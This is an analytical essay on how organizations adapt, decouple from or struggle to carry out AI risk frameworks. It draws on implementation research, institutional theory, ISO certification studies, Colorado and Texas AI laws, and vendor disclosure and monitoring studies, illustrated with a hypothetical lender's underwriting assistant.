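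A credit-card company is about to launch an assistant with the same flaw. Testing by age group would take three weeks and the launch is in two, so the project manager cuts the test and calls this "adapting the framework to our delivery schedule". The company still runs an overall accuracy test. On the savings bank's files, that test would show that 23 of 140 qualified applicants (16%) were wrongly refused, but not that 20 of the 23 were 62 or over.

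Implementation researchers have a system for recording such changes. *The FRAME* (Stirman, Baumann and Miller, 2019) bases it on published descriptions of adapted programs and interviews with 55 mental health providers and administrators. The system covers eight aspects of a change, which are filled in here for the two companies.

| What FRAME records | Savings bank | Credit-card company |
|---|---|---|
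| When | At a scheduled review | Two weeks before launch |
| Planned or reactive | Planned | Reactive |
| Who decided | Risk team and head of underwriting | Project manager |
| What changed | Fairness measure | Testing before launch |
| Whom it covers | All applicants | All applicants |
| Kind of change | Replaced an element | Removed an element |
| Consistent with fidelity | Yes | No |
| Why | Old measure missed wrong refusals | Test would delay the launch |

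FRAME calls any change a "modification" but only a planned one an "adaptation". A change that comes out of a regular cycle of trying something and studying the result also counts as planned, even if the problem it addresses was a surprise. FRAME's possible answers on fidelity include "unknown", for cases where neither theory nor evidence shows whether an element is core. That answer would fit many of NIST's 72 outcomes.

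Even the savings bank's "yes" can be disputed, because comparing wrong refusals relies on the bank's definition of a qualified applicant. If that definition is unfair to older people, the approval rates might reveal it but the new measure would not, so the bank would do better to keep both.

### One charter, more than fifty business units

The best available account of local variation in AI governance is Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues' *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025). From June 2024 to May 2025, they assessed a multinational with more than 50 largely independent business units in retail, hospitality and other industries. They interviewed legal, technical and oversight staff, collected written answers and reviewed documents, covering selected AI systems in waves.

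The company had a charter of AI principles that formally applied to every unit, but it was still developing ways to check compliance. Practice in each unit depended heavily on personal relationships and on whether someone there championed the subject. Some units included fairness measures when they evaluated models, while others looked only at performance. Teams had tools for testing fairness and explaining models, but often couldn't tell which measures mattered for their own system. High-risk projects often had no single escalation route. Practice seemed more consistent where the company had explicitly defined responsibilities, and teams were more likely to use tools already built into their software.

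Jafari Meimandi and colleagues propose a compromise with three layers. Every unit would have to meet a few minimum requirements, such as documenting its models and tracking where data came from. A central team would supply tools, training and advice. The units would decide how to apply them and would report incidents. This is close to the combination DESSI found in schools of a fixed core, local freedom around it and outside help, but nobody has yet tested whether it works for AI.

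The study has other limits. The researchers had no access to code or system data, so they can't say whether the units that tested for fairness had fairer systems. The company chose which systems the researchers examined, and five of the nine authors work at LVMH, the luxury goods group. The assessment covered only AI that the company developed itself. A deployer that buys its AI would probably find the same work harder, since it can't add a fairness measure to a vendor's development process.

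The findings also don't show that variation was beneficial. Some units looked only at performance, and the study describes no reasons they had for leaving out fairness. A unit that sells handbags might have good reasons to skip a fairness test on its sales forecasts, but headquarters couldn't tell it apart from a unit that never thought about fairness.

### Can "adaptation" excuse any omission?

The main objection to treating local change as inevitable and often good is that any manager who drops an inconvenient step can then claim to have adapted the framework, as the credit-card company's project manager did.

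The usual reply is that a change counts as adaptation only if the organization records it, justifies it and measures what happens next. Chambers and colleagues similarly say that adaptation should be "monitored and guided by evidence". But a loose version of this rule would count the credit-card company's cut as adaptation. The company can record the cut, cite the launch date as its reason, and then measure how quickly applicants get a decision, which will probably show good results.

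The rule works better if the measurement has to cover what the original step was for. The company would then have to show that the assistant still treats age groups alike, which requires the comparison it wanted to drop. This stricter rule protects measurement steps in particular, because a company that removes one loses the evidence it would need to show that the removal was harmless.

Even an accurate count of mistakes can mislead. Suppose the lender formally cuts its second readings from 50 files a month to 20, and 2% of files contain a serious mistake that a second reader would catch. The chance of finding at least one in a month falls from 64% (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) to 33% (1 − 0.98²⁰). The lender will find fewer mistakes even if it makes just as many, and a manager could take the lower count as proof that the cut did no harm. The lender should compare mistakes per file read, and wait until it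 has read enough files for the comparison to be reliable.

Records have weaknesses too. Staff may not notice that they have changed a procedure, and Stirman and colleagues warn that they may be reluctant to report dropping a key element. Observation is more reliable but takes far more work. People who make a change may also judge it too favorably. *Examining cultural adaptations of the savvy caregiver program for Korean American caregivers* used FRAME to record 32 modifications to a program for people looking after relatives with dementia, and classed all 32 as consistent with fidelity. That may well be right, since the team used several sources of data and consulted widely. But a bank's risk committee should be wary when the department that wanted the changes judges all of them to be consistent with the framework. FRAME also covers drift from the protocol, as *Adaptations and modifications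 to the 15-method in Danish general practice* makes clear, so recording an omission does not make it an adaptation.

The rule can also be too strict. *Bridging the Governance-Practice Gap* (Jonathan, Kuika Watat and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people at a public body in Kenya where staff had started using generative AI on their own, well before there were any formal controls. Managers responded with informal guidance and closer human oversight. These changes might not meet a requirement for written justification and follow-up, but they were probably better than waiting for a policy. The rule is therefore better for deciding what an organization may claim credit for than for judging whether a change was wise. Filling in eight items for every small adjustment would also be a burden on staff. The lender could keep full records for the steps it considers core and a one-line log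 for the rest.

The date of a record matters a good deal in judging whether a change was an adaptation. Nobody at the lender decided to stop the second readings, but in December the head of underwriting could still write that the team had "moved to a risk-based approach in response to staffing needs". That entry would be fair evidence of an adaptation if it had been written in May, before the first missed reading, and had named a replacement check. Because it was written in December, it shows only that somebody has noticed the gap.

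## The view that frameworks are adopted mainly for appearance

A head of underwriting who writes in December that the team "moved to a risk-based approach" may be writing for an auditor or a board member who has asked about the second readings. Some sociologists would suspect that the lender adopted the whole framework for such readers. On their account, the lender got most of what it wanted in January, when it could start telling customers and regulators that it followed NIST. They would not say the framework decayed after that, because it had already served its main purpose.

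Advocates of fidelity and of adaptation both assume that organizations adopt frameworks to reduce risk. If that is wrong, neither more training nor a better-fitting procedure will help much.

### Formal structure as a source of legitimacy

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, gave the classic version of this account. They suggested that organizations need formal departments, policies and procedures partly because other people expect them. Most theorists at the time assumed that organizations set up these structures to coordinate their work, but researchers kept finding organizations where staff broke the rules and nobody carried out the decisions. A company with the expected offices and procedures looks legitimate, which helps it attract support and survive, whether or not the procedures improve its work. It can also point to them if somebody accuses it of negligence.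 Meyer and Rowan call these expectations "myths" because people accept them without looking at results, not necessarily because they are false.

The expectations often clash with daily work, since general rules fit particular cases badly and take time to follow. An organization that refused to meet them would lose support. If it admitted that its procedures don't suit the work, or promised to reform them, it would be conceding that they are inadequate. Meyer and Rowan argue that organizations tend instead to keep the procedures but do the work differently, which they call decoupling. Managers leave details to professionals, set vague goals, such as treating patients rather than curing them, and avoid collecting data on results.

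This needn't involve fraud. People inside and outside the organization mostly assume that everyone is doing their job properly. Inspection would put that assumption in doubt, so organizations inspect as little as they can, and outsiders such as boards and accrediting agencies often accept credentials without checking them.

Meyer and Rowan's article is theoretical and doesn't measure how common decoupling is. They expected decoupling mainly where results are hard to judge. If a factory's bolts snap, its customers will soon complain, but a lender that refuses a good applicant may never learn of the mistake, and the applicant may not either. AI oversight in lending is therefore a likely place for decoupling.

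### From outside pressure to accepted proof

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, applied similar reasoning to US civil rights law. Congress had banned discrimination at work but left it fairly unclear what employers had to do to comply. Employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Edelman argued that judges gradually came to treat these structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they worked, so employers had in effect helped to decide what the law required of them.

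The same sequence could easily occur at the lender. Suppose a furniture chain offers the lender's loans to its customers, and in late 2025 its purchasing department asks whether the lender has an AI risk framework. This vague question doesn't cover how often anyone checks the assistant, and NIST's framework contains no figure the chain could ask about. The lender cites a board vote, a policy and a named person in charge, all of which an outsider can see. (In other settings, the visible item might be a published bias audit, which New York City requires for some hiring software.) The chain accepts the answer and renews the contract.

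From then on, the lender gains nothing from the chain by doing the second readings. Each one takes an underwriter's time and may turn up a mistake that a refused applicant's lawyer could use. A manager who has to find staff for the backlog in June will know that no customer will ask about the readings.

This outcome depends on the chain accepting the policy as proof. If the chain had asked every quarter for the number of second readings, it would have seen the count fall from 50 in May to 20 in August, and the lender would have had a commercial reason to keep doing them.

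### Two kinds of decoupling

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) divides decoupling into two kinds. Policy-practice decoupling is a gap between the rules and what staff do, as with the lender's abandoned second readings. In means-ends decoupling, staff follow the rules, but the connection between the rules and their goal is weak or unclear. The lender's monthly accuracy test has been an example since August, because staff run it as required but nobody checks the refusal letters.

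Bromley and Powell argue that means-ends decoupling has become the more common and more important kind. Organizations face growing pressure to show that they follow their policies, so they follow them even when nobody can tell whether it helps. As a result, their internal structures grow more complex, they reform constantly, and they divert resources from their core goals. The article is a review of other research, so it argues that this kind is more common without measuring how common it is. Still, it is a useful warning to anyone who wants to fix paper compliance by enforcing procedures more strictly. If the lender's board demands proof that second readings happen 50 times a month, it will probably get 50, but some may take only two minutes.

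For AI, the most direct evidence of a gap between approval and practice comes from the US government's inventory of its own AI systems. In *Governance Readiness Gaps in Organizational AI Deployment*, dos Santos and Mosconi (2026) analyzed 1,757 deployments from it. Agencies reported that an internal review had approved most of these systems, but they reported substantive safeguards for only a small fraction. Approval was associated with more deployment, while safeguards were associated with less. Dos Santos and Mosconi call this pattern "governance theater".

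This pattern is what we would expect if approval were largely for appearance. However, some agencies may have safeguards that they didn't report, and an approval usually takes much less work than a safeguard, so staff shortages alone could produce the same figures. Dos Santos and Mosconi also trace governance failures to agencies' limited control over vendors' systems and limited access to them, which would hinder even an agency that sincerely meant to follow its framework.

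### Certificates and pollution

Researchers have studied certified management standards longer in environmental management than in AI. ISO 14001, first published in 1996, sets requirements for how an organization manages its effects on the environment. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it follows the plan-do-check-act cycle and lets the organization set its own goals.

Aravind and Christmann (2011) compared the environmental performance of facilities with and without an ISO 14001 certificate, and separated the certified ones by how well they had implemented the standard. Overall, certified facilities did not perform significantly better than uncertified ones. Only the high-quality implementers did. Ferron Vilchez (2016) describes the low-quality implementers as firms that had put little time or money into maintaining and updating their management systems. Customers could therefore learn little from the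 certificate alone, because good and poor implementers both had one.

A hypothetical calculation for lenders shows how an average can hide a real benefit. Suppose 30% of certified lenders carry out their AI checks thoroughly and wrongly refuse 4% of qualified applicants. The other 70%, and all uncertified lenders, wrongly refuse 6%. If all the lenders are the same size, the average for certified lenders is:

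0.30 × 4% + 0.70 × 6% = 5.4%

A researcher would need more than 20,000 qualified applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 5.4% and 6% at the usual 5% significance level. Comparing only the thorough lenders with the uncertified ones would require fewer than 2,000 in each. A researcher who doesn't measure implementation could easily conclude that certification is useless, even though the thorough lenders have cut wrongful refusals by a third.

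Aravind and Christmann's results don't show that thorough implementation caused the better performance, since well-run facilities may both take standards seriously and pollute less. The results also don't show why other facilities implemented the standard poorly. Some may have wanted only the certificate, and others may have run short of money after getting it.

### What carries over to AI certificates

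ISO/IEC 42001 shares the main weakness of ISO 14001 as a signal. Neither standard limits the harm itself, such as tons of pollution or wrongly refused loans. Two certified lenders may therefore differ a great deal in what their underwriters do.

The problem seems worse for AI in one respect, because performance is harder to measure. Aravind and Christmann could compare ISO 14001 certification with a measure of environmental performance. Nobody outside a bank can count its wrongful refusals, and the lender in the example doesn't count them either. This would make it hard for researchers to repeat the comparison for AI, and for customers to notice that a certified lender was no better than its competitors. Meyer and Rowan's theory implies that decoupling should be easier under these conditions. However, ISO/IEC 42001 is only three years old, so few certificate holders have had time to let their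 compliance lapse.

Surveillance audits between renewals should make complete neglect difficult. Their effect depends on whether the auditor examines the second readings or the policy that requires them.

### Laws that protect companies with a framework

Companies would have a strong reason to adopt a framework for appearance if courts or regulators had to accept it as proof of care. A safe harbor, a legal rule that shields anyone who meets certain conditions from liability, could create this incentive. Colorado and Texas both passed AI laws with such provisions, but Colorado has since repealed its version.

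Colorado passed its first AI law in 2024. According to the Colorado General Assembly's summary of *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), courts would have presumed that a deployer had used reasonable care if it had, among other things, a risk management program, an impact assessment and annual reviews. The state could still have rebutted the presumption. A separate defense covered companies that followed a recognized framework. The insurance publisher IRMI quotes wording that named both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001. But adopting a framework would not have been enough for this defense, because a company also had to discover the violation, for example through internal review or adversarial testing, and cure it.

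The state never implemented that law. In May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The date could still slip. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI, though Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the January date on 20 November. The new law has no framework defense and, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* points out, no duty to run a risk management program. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, complying with the new law is also no defense to breaking another law.

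The replacement is more specific about daily work. Someone who receives an unfavorable decision that AI materially influenced can ask for "meaningful human review", which the deployer must provide as far as is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the available primary evidence, and not default to the system's output. An underwriter who signs after reading only the assistant's summary would fail this test, whatever the lender's policy said.

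Enforcement may be light, though. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. Until 2030, companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, quotes the department's plan to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" and complains that the promise isn't binding. One might have the opposite worry, that this focus would miss a reviewer who quietly signs whatever the assistant drafts, because that behavior is hard to catch and not egregious.

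Texas has a framework defense in a law that took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The law firm Baker Botts lists substantial compliance with NIST's framework as a safe harbor on its own. The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* is narrower. Under this provision, a company escapes liability if it both discovers the violation through an internal review process and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework. A company that adopted a framework and then stopped checking for violations would probably not have discovered the violation, so the defense would not help it.

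| Law | Status in December 2026 | What a company needs besides a framework |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, 2024 | Repealed before the state implemented it | To discover and cure the violation |
| Colorado, 2026 | Starts 1 January 2027 | No framework defense |
| Texas | In force since 1 January 2026 | To discover the violation through internal review |

The Texas defense still leaves some room for companies to adopt a framework mainly for appearance. The act doesn't define substantial compliance, and the defense requires a company to discover a violation but not to fix it. When the attorney general investigates a complaint, much of what he can request is a "high-level description", for example of how a deployer monitors its system, although he can also request performance metrics and other relevant documents.

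The lender has little need for the defense. The Texas ban on AI discrimination covers only intentional discrimination, and a federally insured bank satisfies it by following banking law. The act also presumes that everyone used reasonable care, whether or not they used a framework.

So neither state lets a company avoid liability merely by showing it has adopted a framework. This weakens the case that AI statutes are driving adoption for show, at least in these two states. Customers, or a jury in an ordinary negligence case, might still be impressed by a framework that nobody follows.

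### How a symbolic policy can become real

Meyer and Rowan themselves gave a reason to doubt that policies adopted for show continue to have no effect on practice. Staff who publicly support a policy often feel committed to making things work behind the scenes, partly to avoid embarrassment. Meyer and Rowan thought these commitments might even make organizations more effective in the long run, though they took no position on whether decoupled organizations are worse for society overall.

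Hiring a specialist is one way this could happen. Suppose the lender appoints an AI risk officer mainly because the furniture chain would like to see one. She has a professional reputation to protect and will probably want to know why the second readings stopped. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry. It found that responsible AI work had become more professional and routine and that companies had increasingly adopted tools and guidelines for it, but that many practitioners still lacked training and support from their organizations. This looks more like slow, under-resourced progress than pure display, though most of the studies relied on interviews, and people whose job is responsible AI may overestimate how much of it is done. A specialist can also make the problem worse if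 the lender judges her by the number of documents she produces.

Outside pressure can have a lasting effect too, as with the American school districts that kept evaluating their projects after Congress stopped requiring it.

Public commitments probably work best when they are specific. Nobody can disprove the lender's announcement that it is "committed to responsible AI", but if it announces that a second underwriter decides 50 loans afresh each month, a journalist or a former employee can show that this didn't happen for any loans in November.

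### Telling appearance from lack of means

A gap between policy and practice doesn't reveal anyone's motives. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinationals to study how firms respond to social demands. Firms under identical pressure departed from their policies in different ways and for different reasons. Where local managers responded without coordination across the firm, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes developed unintentionally.

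The main rival explanation is that organizations want to follow their frameworks but lack the staff, skills or access to do so. The two explanations predict different things on at least four points.

| What to look at | If appearance is the main cause | If lack of means is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that staff skip | Those outsiders can't see, even cheap ones | Costly or difficult ones, even if outsiders can see them |
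| When activity rises | Before an audit or a customer's review | When a backlog clears or new staff arrive |
| Effect of extra money | More policies and reports | More checks |
| Data on mistakes | Managers avoid collecting it | Managers want it but can't get it |

The lender's switch-off procedure fits the first explanation better. Giving the head of credit risk the right to disable the assistant would take little effort, but customers can't see that the bank hasn't done it. The bank may also simply have overlooked it. The second readings fit the other explanation better, since the team did 200 of them between February and May even though no outsider was counting, and stopped when it ran short of underwriters. Even so, when the managers had to cut something, they chose work that nobody outside the bank would miss.

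A burst of activity before an audit is limited evidence that a framework was adopted for appearance, because an audit may also give a willing manager the argument she needs to get more staff. A better test is how a team uses extra resources. If the lender gives the personal-loan team another reviewer in January and the second readings return to 50 a month, the team was probably short of time. If the new reviewer spends the spring preparing documents for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, appearance is the better explanation.

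## The view that deployers lack the means to do what frameworks ask

The third view is that the lender wants to follow its policy but lacks the skill, authority or information to do so, or has a framework that doesn't fit the kind of system it runs. An extra reviewer could restart the lender's second readings, but couldn't make the vendor explain what it changed in August, give the head of credit risk the access rights to switch the assistant off, or invent a good test for refusal letters. If this view is right, stricter enforcement will mostly produce more paperwork, because staff can't fix these problems by trying harder.

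### Awareness has grown faster than skill

The broadest evidence comes from Deng and colleagues' review of 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. In the early studies, many developers didn't see fairness or explainability as part of their work, and some tested for bias only after a public complaint. Studies since 2023 more often describe specialist jobs and established testing procedures. One researcher interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and again in 2023, and they thought people around them had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

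More than 120 of the studies found that even people assigned to this work often lacked expertise or training, and more than 120 mentioned weak organizational support. Some practitioners deleted the column recording people's sex and assumed that this dealt with bias, although a model can often infer sex from other data. Others ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to argue that the model was fair. An auditor who only looked for evidence of a fairness test might well have passed both groups.

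More than 100 studies also described tools and guidance as too abstract or too general. Practitioners who build chatbots, for example, found that standard fairness software suits systems that sort people into categories but helps little with the tone or accuracy of a conversation. The lender would have the same trouble, because such software could compare approval rates by age but couldn't check whether a refusal letter gives the real reason. Only 19 of the 161 studies proposed something designed for a particular application, industry or stage of development.

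Many of the people in these studies were developers, so the review is weaker evidence about deployers. Deng and colleagues note that researchers have paid less attention to procurement and compliance staff, on whom a deployer relies heavily. Most of the studies also concern older predictive systems rather than generative AI. A deployer is probably worse off in some ways than these developers, who can at least examine their own model, but parts of its task are easier because a second reading needs an experienced underwriter and no knowledge of machine learning.

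The counts show how many studies reported a problem, not how many companies have it. Only two of the studies ran controlled experiments, and people explaining why their work fell short may find it easier to blame the budget than themselves.

### Seeing a problem without being able to act

Training won't help much if the people who notice a problem have no power over it. Simons and Broniatowski explored this possibility in their simulated lender, where GPT-5.5 played the staff. The model gave 120 answers across four roles, two AI systems and three hard cases: a poorly justified refusal, a possible disparity in lending by race or a similar characteristic, and staff who had come to rely too heavily on the tool.

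A language model then scored each answer from 0 to 2 on several components. Language models therefore both played the staff and judged them.

All 120 answers earned full marks for understanding the role, translating the framework into tasks and saying who was responsible for what. They differed on whether the work gave people at another level of the organization something they could use, and on whether someone with the power to change things received it and sent back a decision. An answer counted as strongly connected only if the grader gave it full marks on both of these points.

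| Simulated role | Answers strongly connected to other levels and to authority |
|---|---|
| Enterprise executive | 30 of 30 |
| Line executive | 18 of 30 |
| Middle manager | 6 of 30 |
| System owner | 3 of 30 |

At the lender, the system owner looks after the assistant from day to day. She may be the first to notice that underwriters have stopped opening payslips, but she can't shorten their queue or pause the tool. Executives can do both, but they don't see whether underwriters open the payslips. Simons and Broniatowski conclude that she has to report what she sees in a form executives can use, and that executives have to pass their decision back to the people who must carry it out.

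The top row of the table is unsurprising, because executives have authority by definition and the scoring rewarded answers for connecting to authority. The bottom row is more interesting, because the simulated system owners knew who made the decisions but still rarely described a way to get one made. Real system owners might do better because they can phone a colleague in the risk department, or worse because many won't know whose decision it is.

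### A framework that fits scores better than drafts

The same simulation tested whether the framework suited the system. Full fit required a clear purpose, actual use that still matched the intended use, and risks that the organization could see and correct from its own position. The framework fully fit the conventional scoring model in all 60 answers, but it fully fit the underwriting assistant in only 33 of 60.

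With a scoring model, a risk team can track the scores, the cutoff for approval, and how often underwriters override the result. An assistant that writes summaries affects what an underwriter notices and how she thinks about a doubtful case, and no log records that. Even if every figure in a summary is correct, the lender could still have a problem because the summary puts a missed payment in the first line and a pay rise in the last.

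The grader also checked whether each answer contained a concrete mechanism that would make harm less likely or less severe. It found one in 17 of 60 answers for the scoring model and 5 of 60 for the assistant. All 22 of these answers also had full fit and a strong connection to authority, but another 16 answers had both and lacked such a mechanism.

Overreliance on the assistant was the hardest case. The framework fully fitted the system in 16 of 20 answers, but none of the 20 earned full marks for reducing the risk. The simulated staff could describe the problem well enough but didn't propose a convincing way to correct it. Simons and Broniatowski want to repeat the exercise with real teams, in other industries and with several graders. Until someone does, these results are good reason to look for the problem in real banks but only weak evidence that it exists there.

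### What vendors withhold and what they don't know

A deployer also depends on its vendor for facts about the system. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks AI vendors to fill in a form with 23 open-ended questions about their products. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people from vendors and public agencies.

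Twenty-two of the 39 forms received the lowest possible score on training data. One vendor wrote only that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods". Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, and 18 of those mentioned a measure without giving a number. Another vendor reported 90% accuracy "based on internal testing", but a buyer can learn very little from that figure without a description of the test. Vendors were more forthcoming about what their products were for, and 16 forms got the top score on that point.

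The vendors gave two main reasons for saying so little. They worried that competitors would read the forms, either in the coalition's registry or through public records requests. And many had built their product on another company's model, so they didn't know what data had gone into it. A buyer can sometimes solve the first problem with a confidentiality agreement. The second is harder to solve because the vendor doesn't have the information to disclose.

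These forms were voluntary, and vendors treated them partly as advertising. A bank that required answers before buying would probably learn more, but it would need some bargaining power. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a paper on AI in public institutions, reports that buyers often lack the capacity to evaluate systems or negotiate with large technology firms, and that vendors invoke trade secrets.

The EU's rules only partly solve this. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) explains that under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must give certain information to the company that builds an application on it, and that company gives the deployer instructions for use. Anything further depends on what the companies agree among themselves. Once the Act's high-risk rules apply, the lender may have to explain to a refused applicant the main elements of a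 decision made with the help of a model whose developer it has never dealt with.

### Monitoring without settled methods

If the vendor won't say how well the assistant works, the lender can try to measure it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, written for NIST by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), lists the obstacles to doing this, drawn from 87 papers and from comments at workshops in 2025.

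Besides asking for more guidance, participants said they often didn't know what to measure. They also lacked reliable sets of correct answers to compare an AI system's output with, and they wanted thresholds for when a fall in performance should trigger a review. The lender has correct answers for its accuracy test because an applicant's income is printed on the payslip, but it has nothing similar for refusal letters, where two experienced underwriters might disagree about the main reason for turning someone down.

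Participants also asked how to document changes in users' behavior as they get used to a tool, such as when the lender's underwriters stopped opening payslips. How people interact with AI took up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published papers, which may mean researchers have neglected it. Participants mentioned the cost of monitoring and the difficulty of hiring qualified staff as well. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" The simulated system owners had the same trouble.

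Rao and colleagues recorded opinions, so their report can't show how common any of these obstacles is. At the largest workshop, roughly 42 of the 157 participants described themselves as deployers or distribution platforms, and about 84 as academic researchers. (They could choose more than one description.)

A deployer can also make simple checks without standards. The lender could ask an underwriter to compare 20 refusal letters a month with the files behind them. She would miss some subtle errors, but she would probably notice a letter that attributed the refusal to a debt the applicant had already repaid.

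### Changes nobody announces

Monitoring is harder when the system keeps changing. One workshop participant described the difficulty of "adapting to rapid releases from vendors" and checking new features against company policy before they go live. The problem is worse when a vendor changes a model without telling anyone, because the deployer doesn't know there is anything to check.

The lender's vendor at least mentioned the August change in its release notes. Suppose it makes another change without notice, and the share of files in which the assistant gets income or debt seriously wrong rises from 2% to 4%. Each month the lender tests the assistant on a fresh set of 200 closed files. It expects about 4 errors and investigates if it finds 8 or more, a rule that would cause a false alarm in about 5% of months. After the change it should expect about 8 errors, but it will find 8 or more only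 55% of the time. The first month's test therefore has a 45% chance of missing the change, and by then the assistant may have misread several weeks of real applications.

With two weeks' notice, the lender could run the old and new versions on the same files and read every case where the results differed. That would be a far more sensitive test for little extra work, but the lender can't do it unless the vendor gives notice and keeps the old version available.

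Some changes bring AI into software that had none. *Fairness Theatre* describes how AI features enter public institutions' existing systems through subscriptions, donations and purchases too small to trigger a review. The lender's car-loan assistant arrived similarly, in an update to software the team already had. Even a thorough purchasing checklist would have missed it because the update didn't involve a purchase.

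### Tools the deployer never chose

Employees also bring in AI themselves. Suppose an underwriter finds the assistant's summaries clumsy and pastes applicants' bank statements into a chatbot on her personal account. The chatbot isn't in the inventory, the monthly accuracy test doesn't cover it, and switching off the official assistant wouldn't stop her using it. Only the second readings, which the lender abandoned, could have covered a tool it didn't know about, because they compare final decisions regardless of which tool influenced them.

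Bello and Hastings (2026) argue in *Governing Bring Your Own AI* that NIST's framework and others like it assume the organization controls the AI. They reviewed 24 studies of the risks and 6 framework documents, then built a mathematical model of how well different controls work. For the model, they assumed rather than measured that only a quarter of a framework's coverage remains enforceable when staff use personal accounts.

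The model also implies that banning personal accounts leaves the risk almost unchanged, but this result follows almost entirely from its assumptions. It lowers the risk only for technical controls, such as software that blocks confidential files from leaving the network, and it assumes that a ban includes none.

Bello and Hastings's better argument concerns how employees behave. People turn to personal tools when the approved ones are slow, unavailable or badly suited to the task, and banning personal tools without providing a usable alternative tends to make employees hide their use of them. If so, the lender might reduce its risk more by improving the assistant's summaries than by rewriting its policy.

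### Is a lack of means just a budget choice?

A skeptic could reply that a bank able to buy an AI assistant can afford to check it. If a careful second reading takes half an hour, 50 a month take 25 hours, or about a sixth of one underwriter's time. On this view, a mid-sized bank that says it can't spare the time has decided that other work matters more. This explanation would then be the same as the previous one, in which the lender wanted the framework mainly for appearance.

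Some of the evidence supports the skeptic. Deng and colleagues found that leaders often resisted responsible AI work when it would cost money or delay a launch, and that companies prioritized product development when assigning engineers. Simons and Broniatowski point out that the easiest parts of a framework, such as meetings, dashboards and policies, are often the most visible. Slowing a deployment or giving someone the power to restrict a tool costs more. A company that pays only for the easy parts will look much like one that adopted the framework for show.

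But the lender's gaps differ in how much the lender can do about them.

| Gap | What would close it | Is it within the lender's control? |
|---|---|---|
| Second readings have stopped | About 25 hours of underwriters' time a month | Yes |
| The head of credit risk can't switch the assistant off | Access rights and a written procedure | Yes, at little cost |
| Nobody checks the refusal letters | Staff time, and eventually a reliable test | Partly |
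| The vendor may change the model without notice | A contract that requires notice | Only if the vendor agrees |
| The lender doesn't know what data trained the model | Disclosure by the model's developer | Mostly not |

The skeptic is right about the first two rows and has a fair point about the third. The last two involve information that the lender may be unable to get at any price it could afford, but it could still decline to use a system it can't check. A lender without the information may be excused for not running a test, but not for going ahead as if the system had passed. Changing vendors may not help much, because many products rely on the same few models. One person told Kuehnert and colleagues that "everyone is using GPT".

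A deployer's capacity can also grow. In *From Pilot Trap to Institutional Capacity*, Tian (2026) describes 18 months of introducing AI at a large Chinese hospital and argues that organizations develop much of their ability to govern AI by using it. The hospital suspended one of its AI-supported services until it had settled who had authority over updates. This is a single case, and members of the research team had helped to document the project as it happened. The hospital had also built one of its main systems itself, so it didn't need a vendor's permission to control the updates. Still, the case suggests that the lender could reasonably be expected to have fewer gaps by November, even though it could hardly have had every skill in place in January.

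Even where money is the obstacle, a board that spends too little on oversight hasn't necessarily adopted its framework for appearance. It might underestimate the work or care more about quick loan decisions. What it tells outsiders is a better guide to its motives. If the lender can pay for only 20 second readings a month and tells the furniture chain so, a small budget explains the shortfall. If the board knows that only 20 are done and keeps advertising 50, appearance is the better explanation. The board may also believe that all 50 are still being done, because the person who watched the count fall had no way to tell anyone who could act on it.

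## How much of an adopted framework do deployers carry out?

If surveyed in November, the lender's directors would probably give a sincere but wrong answer, because they may still believe that 50 second readings happen every month. Most of the evidence on how much of a framework deployers carry out comes from asking people in similar positions. Their answers show what they believe and which problems they are willing to admit. Published documents are somewhat better evidence because anyone can check them, but companies choose what to publish. The best evidence comes from outside inspectors who examine records and systems directly, and there is very little of it.

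The most useful figure would be the share of a framework's steps that a representative group of deployers carries out in a given month, but nobody seems to have measured it. The existing figures cover narrower questions, and it matters a good deal who asked those questions and who answered them.

### What executives say about their own programs

The American Arbitration Association's *Most Organizations Have AI Governance; Few Say It Works in Practice* (2026) reports a survey of 500 senior legal and executive leaders at large US and Canadian organizations. While 87% said their organization had some form of AI governance, only 22% said it was operating effectively. The association is a nonprofit that mainly settles disputes outside court. It also promotes AI governance standards, so it has some interest in finding a gap, though a weaker one than a company that sells audits would have.

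In *The AI Governance Gap*, the American Arbitration Association reports that about 56% of respondents described good structures with inconsistent execution, and another 20% saw a significant gap between policy and practice. About three-quarters therefore admitted some shortfall. This is informative because executives rarely have a reason to exaggerate their own failures. But "inconsistent execution" could describe a bank that misses one second reading in ten or one that has stopped doing them.

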